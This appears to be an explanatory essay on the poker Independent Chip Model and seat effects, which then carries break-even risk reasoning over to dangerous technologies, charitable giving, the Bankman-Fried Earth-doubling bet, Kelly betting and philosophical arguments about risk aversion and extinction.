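In the usual form of poker, two players must post bets, called the small blind and the big blind, before seeing their cards. After each hand, the blinds move to the next players around the table. The ICM uses only the stacks, so it gives the same answer no matter who must post the blinds next.

Li and Huang measured what this leaves out. They took a tournament with three players, blinds of 1 and 2 chips, and prizes of $750,000 and $250,000, in which players could only fold or go all-in. An existing algorithm solved each hand repeatedly, each time updating the values of the positions to which it could lead. The ICM values three equal stacks at $333,333 each. The values calculated from the game depend on the seat:

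| Chips each | Button (no forced bet) | Small blind | Big blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $347,328 | $337,450 | $315,220 |
| 15 | $341,568 | $335,458 | $322,973 |
| 20 | $339,875 | $334,080 | $326,043 |

A player's position can justify taking more or less risk than the ICM implies. A player who is about to post the big blind gets less from folding than the model implies, so should gamble more readily. A player about to move to a better seat can be more patient.

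The gap between the best and worst seats is $13,832 when players have 20 chips each, but $32,108 when they have 10 each, because the same blinds take a larger share of each stack. Organizers raise the blinds mainly to move the tournament along, often every 20 or 30 minutes, according to EBSCO's *Poker Tournaments*. Rising blinds use up a short stack faster, which gives its player less reason to wait and more reason to gamble. A player with more chips can have more reason to wait, because the blinds may eliminate a shorter stack first.

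Li and Huang also tested how much these errors hurt a player's results. An error that changes the value of every outcome equally does not affect which choice looks best, but a smaller error in only one outcome can. They built one strategy on the ICM and another on the values calculated from the game, then played each against the same opponents from all 946 possible combinations of stacks and seats.

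The second strategy earned $214 more per hand on average, from a prize pool of $1 million. The median gain was only $76, because a minority of positions accounted for much of the total. The average gain was $92 when the stacks were most even and $434 when they were most unequal.

About 61% of the gain came from accounting for seats. The other 39% remained when Li and Huang averaged the values over all the seats, and they give two reasons for it. Chips move in large jumps, so a short-stacked player whom both opponents can eliminate goes broke far more often than would be expected from their chip share. Players also change their strategy as the stacks change, which the formula doesn't account for. These figures come from a small game with only two actions, so they may not carry over to full poker.

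Future Game Simulation corrects part of the problem without solving a whole tournament. According to ICMIZER's *How FGS Future Game Simulation Calculator Works*, the program takes the stacks that would result from a decision, moves each player to the next seat, deducts the new blinds, and calculates equilibrium play for the following hand. It then values the original decision by the results of that hand. Melcher found that this method was significantly more accurate than the standard formulas.

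## Applying the lesson outside poker and to human survival

The break-even formula also applies outside poker, whenever someone gambles with one thing, such as money or economic output, but ultimately cares about another, such as human well-being.

Some people who worry about human extinction have noticed the connection with tournaments. A post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, discussed absorbing states, which nobody can leave after entering. A poker player, jkraybill, commented that it was the best explanation they had read of why tournament play differs so much from cash-game play. Another commenter agreed that a player must stay in the game to win, and applied this to inventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, because people may get only one or a few attempts.

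Neither commenter mentioned the ICM, and a few forum comments don't show that the comparison is popular. "Stay in the game" is only part of the lesson, because going broke is just as final in a winner-take-all tournament, where the risk premium is zero. How much caution is justified depends on how much a win would add to what the player values.

### Carrying the calculation over

Applying the calculation outside poker takes four steps:

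1. Name the resource at stake.
2. Name what finally matters.
3. Estimate how much of what matters each amount of the resource would bring. In poker, the ICM does this using the prize list.
4. Estimate the value of declining, including the dangers of waiting and the chance of a better bet later.

Suppose a civilization could try a dangerous new technology that would double its economic output if it succeeded and cause extinction if it failed. Let the civilization's future be worth 100 without the technology and 0 after extinction. If people are already well off, doubling output might raise that value only to 110.

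| Case | Decline | Succeed | Break-even chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success doubles the value of the future | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| Success adds 10% to the value | 100 | 110 | 91% |
| Success adds 10%, and waiting carries a 10% risk of extinction | 90 | 110 | 82% |

The technology doubles output in every row. Someone who looked only at output would accept any chance of survival above 50%, but in the second row that would be a terrible bet.

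The third row assumes that success removes the danger of waiting, as a technology that prevented pandemics might. If the 10% risk remained after success, succeeding would be worth only 99, and the break-even chance would go back to 91%.

The civilization could also delay the attempt. Suppose it spent ten years on safety research, with a 2% risk of extinction from other causes during that time, and then tried the technology with a 95% chance of success. That plan is worth 0.98 × 0.95 × 110, or 102.4, so an immediate attempt would need about a 93% chance of success to match it. An immediate attempt with a 92% chance would be better than never trying but worse than waiting.

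Competition has the opposite effect. If a rival will try anyway, with an 80% chance of success, declining is worth only 88. A country with an 85% chance would then do better to try first, even though everyone would be better off if neither country tried. An enforceable agreement would restore the value of declining to 100.

People can also be too reluctant to take risks. *When your tournament life becomes a liability*, an article on the poker professional Phil Galfond's website, describes a natural bias towards staying in a tournament, because busting out feels "more like death in a video game" than like losing money. But a player can't preserve a stack by folding when forced bets keep shrinking it. Similarly, avoiding new risks may not keep a civilization safe if it already faces serious dangers.

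### When probable ruin is worth risking

If value increases linearly with a resource, a gamble can be right even when it will probably end in ruin. In Demaree's *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, all 1,024 residents of a town have a fatal parasite. A pharmacist will cure one randomly chosen resident for each gold coin. The buyer has one coin, but the pharmacist also offers a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, which the buyer can repeat as often as they like.

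Spending the coin immediately gives each resident a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. Ten wins in a row would pay for everyone's cure, with a probability of 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. A buyer who gambles will almost certainly save nobody, but the average number saved rises from 1 to 1.22. Every resident has a reason to want the buyer to gamble, because it improves their own chance of living.

This depends on the buyer having to stake everything each time. One commenter calculated that a buyer who could bet one coin at a time, for as long as necessary, would have about a 3.9% chance of saving the whole town, which works out to 40 people on average. The odds of each bet are the same, but a buyer who survives a loss can keep using the advantage. For the same reason, a strong poker player should be especially careful about going broke. If the pharmacist allowed only ten rounds, staking everything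 would again be best.

The good done by charitable giving can be nearly proportional to the amount given. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. The *risk aversion* entry in its forum's wiki argues that altruists should be close to risk-neutral about money, because the returns from giving diminish much more slowly than the returns from spending on oneself. For example, a homeowner gains little from a second house, but a donor who houses a second family may do as much good as by housing the first.

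How much risk a donor should take depends on how much they give. Demaree endorses staking all of a typical donor's giving on a 51% double-or-nothing bet. With the annual budget of GiveWell, which recommends charities, Demaree would refuse the bet at 51% but accept it at 60%. These answers imply that a second budget of that size would do less than 96% as much good as the first, but at least two-thirds as much.

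Wiblin (2022) wrote in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* that he would choose a 10% chance of $15 million to give away over a certain $1 million, because even $15 million spread over several years would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields he would support. Between a 10% chance of $15 billion and a certain $1 billion, he leaned towards the certain sum, because he thought $15 billion might multiply total funding for neglected causes by a factor of two to five.

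The larger gamble is worth taking if $15 billion would do more than ten times as much good as $1 billion. Suppose the benefit grows with the logarithm of total funding, so each doubling of funding adds the same amount of good. If $15 billion would double a field's funding, it would do 10.7 times as much good as $1 billion, and the gamble would be narrowly worth taking. If it would instead multiply the field's funding by five, it would do only 6.8 times as much good, and the gamble would not be worth taking.

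Even small donors have some reason for caution. As Wiblin points out, a recession can hurt many donors at once, so a movement whose members all take similar risks could lose much of its funding. A loss can also do harm beyond leaving the donor with nothing. If a foundation gambles away money that charities were relying on, their staff and projects lose that support.

### The Earth-doubling bet

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to effective altruism, took risk neutrality much further. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

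Bankman-Fried agreed to play the game, with caveats. His first was about the value curve. A second Earth might not double the total value, because if both were in the same universe, people from one might eventually have settled the other anyway. Cowen told him to assume he really was getting two Earths. If two are worth twice as much as one, the break-even chance is 50% and the bet is favourable.

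Repeating the bet gives the same numbers as the parasite example. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any are left is 1 in 840. After 100 rounds, the expected number is 7.2 and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10³⁰. Each extra round raises the expected number, but someone who keeps playing forever is certain to lose everything. Cowen compared this to the St. Petersburg paradox, a coin-flipping game that has an infinite expected payout but nearly always pays very little. Bankman-Fried replied that the result might instead be "an enormously valuable existence".

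The two examples affect existing people differently. Gambling in Demaree's town raises each resident's chance of survival from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 840. Ten rounds of Cowen's game would lower each existing person's chance of survival from near certainty to 1 in 840, in exchange for a small chance of creating many other people. A person could consistently accept the pharmacist's bet and refuse Cowen's if they think that new lives don't fully make up for lives lost.

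Demaree would refuse partly for that reason, and also objected to imposing the bet on people who don't want it. But Demaree admitted that better terms could meet these objections, and had no firm answer to a version with an even chance of creating a million Earths and the approval of 60% of voters in a worldwide election. A commenter suggested capping how valuable the world can be. A cap would eventually stop the doubling, but one round would still be worthwhile if a million Earths were more than twice as good as one.

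Another commenter doubted that winning such a 51% bet would produce the promised second Earth. That is a good reason to refuse Cowen's original terms, because even a 4% chance that a win would produce no second Earth would make the bet lose value on average.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, relayed a report that Judge Kaplan had called Bankman-Fried a man willing to flip a coin on the existence of life on earth. Wiblin, who works at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, hadn't taken the answer literally. He said on the charity's podcast that a donor with $10 billion would already struggle to find more to fund in Bankman-Fried's chosen causes, so risking ruin for a trillion made no sense. His guest, the forecaster and poker player Nate Silver, had interviewed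 Bankman-Fried five or six times and thought he was fairly serious.

Bankman-Fried's fraud is weak evidence about how an honest altruist should bet. He was risking his customers' money, and someone who can keep the winnings while others bear the losses has a reason to take too much risk, whatever the shape of the value curve.

### Kelly betting and caution about value itself

Silver's own rule was to maximize expected returns while keeping the risk of going broke very low. Gamblers often use the Kelly criterion to decide how much to stake. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed it in 1956 as a way to make money grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose a double-or-nothing bet wins with probability *p*, and a gambler stakes a share *f* of their money each time. The long-run growth rate is

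*p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

which is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20%, and their money will typically grow by about 2% per round. Staking everything gives higher expected winnings, but the gambler would have only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds. Even the Kelly stake is too risky for many people. Over 100 rounds, Demaree calculates, it has a 9.3% chance of losing at least half the money, compared with 0.58% for a stake of 8%.

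Kelly betting and the ICM justify caution differently. The case for Kelly betting rests on how money multiplies over repeated bets when the gambler can choose the stake. The ICM can justify caution about a single bet, because the prizes make extra chips worth less. A Kelly bettor would never stake everything unless a win were certain, so the civilization's break-even chance of survival would be 100%, rather than the 91% under the ICM approach. But Kelly betting is based on growth over many rounds, so it gives little guidance for a gamble that can happen only once.

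Some philosophers defend a different kind of caution, which applies to value itself. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but Pettigrew thinks she can rationally choose the first. Diminishing returns can't explain that choice, since every species counts equally. He relies on Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious person gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

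This kind of caution can favour human extinction. A long future might be wonderful or terrible, and preventing extinction makes both more likely. Pettigrew assumes that a donation to prevent extinction would raise the chance of a long happy future by three times as much as the chance of a long miserable one. Expected value favours donating, but he argues that a sufficiently risk-averse person should instead help bring about a peaceful end to humanity.

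In a simplified example, a happy future is worth 100, a miserable one −100 and extinction 0. If humanity survives, the future has a 70% chance of being happy and a 30% chance of being miserable, so the expected value of survival is 40. Buchak's method starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by an adjusted chance of getting it. For someone cautious enough to square that chance, survival is worth −100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2, which is slightly worse than extinction. The same person would value an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25, half its expected value.

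The ICM can't produce this answer, because no tournament prize is worse than nothing. The model justifies caution because the value of winning is limited, whereas Pettigrew's argument depends on the possibility that surviving is worse than losing.

Pettigrew also argues that moral decisions should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. This would extend his conclusion to people who are not risk-averse themselves. The published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), challenges longtermism, the view that ensuring a long and good future should be a top priority.

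*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), a reply in the same journal issue, disputes the need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. It adds that there is no fixed group of future people to consult, because present choices affect who will exist and what their attitudes will be. Even if strong caution were justified, the paper argues, it would not follow that anyone should hasten extinction. People could instead work directly on making a terrible future less likely.

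### Where the analogy is weakest

A poker player knows the prizes before the tournament starts, but nobody has a comparable list for civilization, so whether a risk seems worth taking depends heavily on the values someone assumes. If success would raise the value of the future by 5%, the break-even chance of survival is 95%; if it would raise the value by 25%, the break-even chance is 80%. Someone who expects a future ten times as valuable should accept any chance of survival above 10%. Two people who agree on the method and the danger can therefore still disagree about whether to take the risk.

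The curve may not flatten. Someone who has $5,000 and needs $10,000 for a life-saving operation should take a double-or-nothing bet at much worse than even odds, because the second $5,000 is worth far more to them than the first. One commenter on Demaree's post similarly preferred, for humanity, an even chance of extinction or settlement across many galaxies to a guaranteed 100 million years of flourishing within the solar system.

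The analogy is also misleading about bystanders. Gilbert proved that under the ICM, a fair bet between two players benefits everyone else at the table, but extinction leaves no prizes and no other players to collect them.

This matters most when the person deciding has more to gain than everyone else. Suppose success would triple the value of the future for the developer of a dangerous technology but raise it by only 10% for everyone else, and failure would kill everyone. The developer would break even with a 33% chance of survival, while everyone else would need 91%. Everyone else would therefore have a strong reason to stop the developer from taking the gamble.
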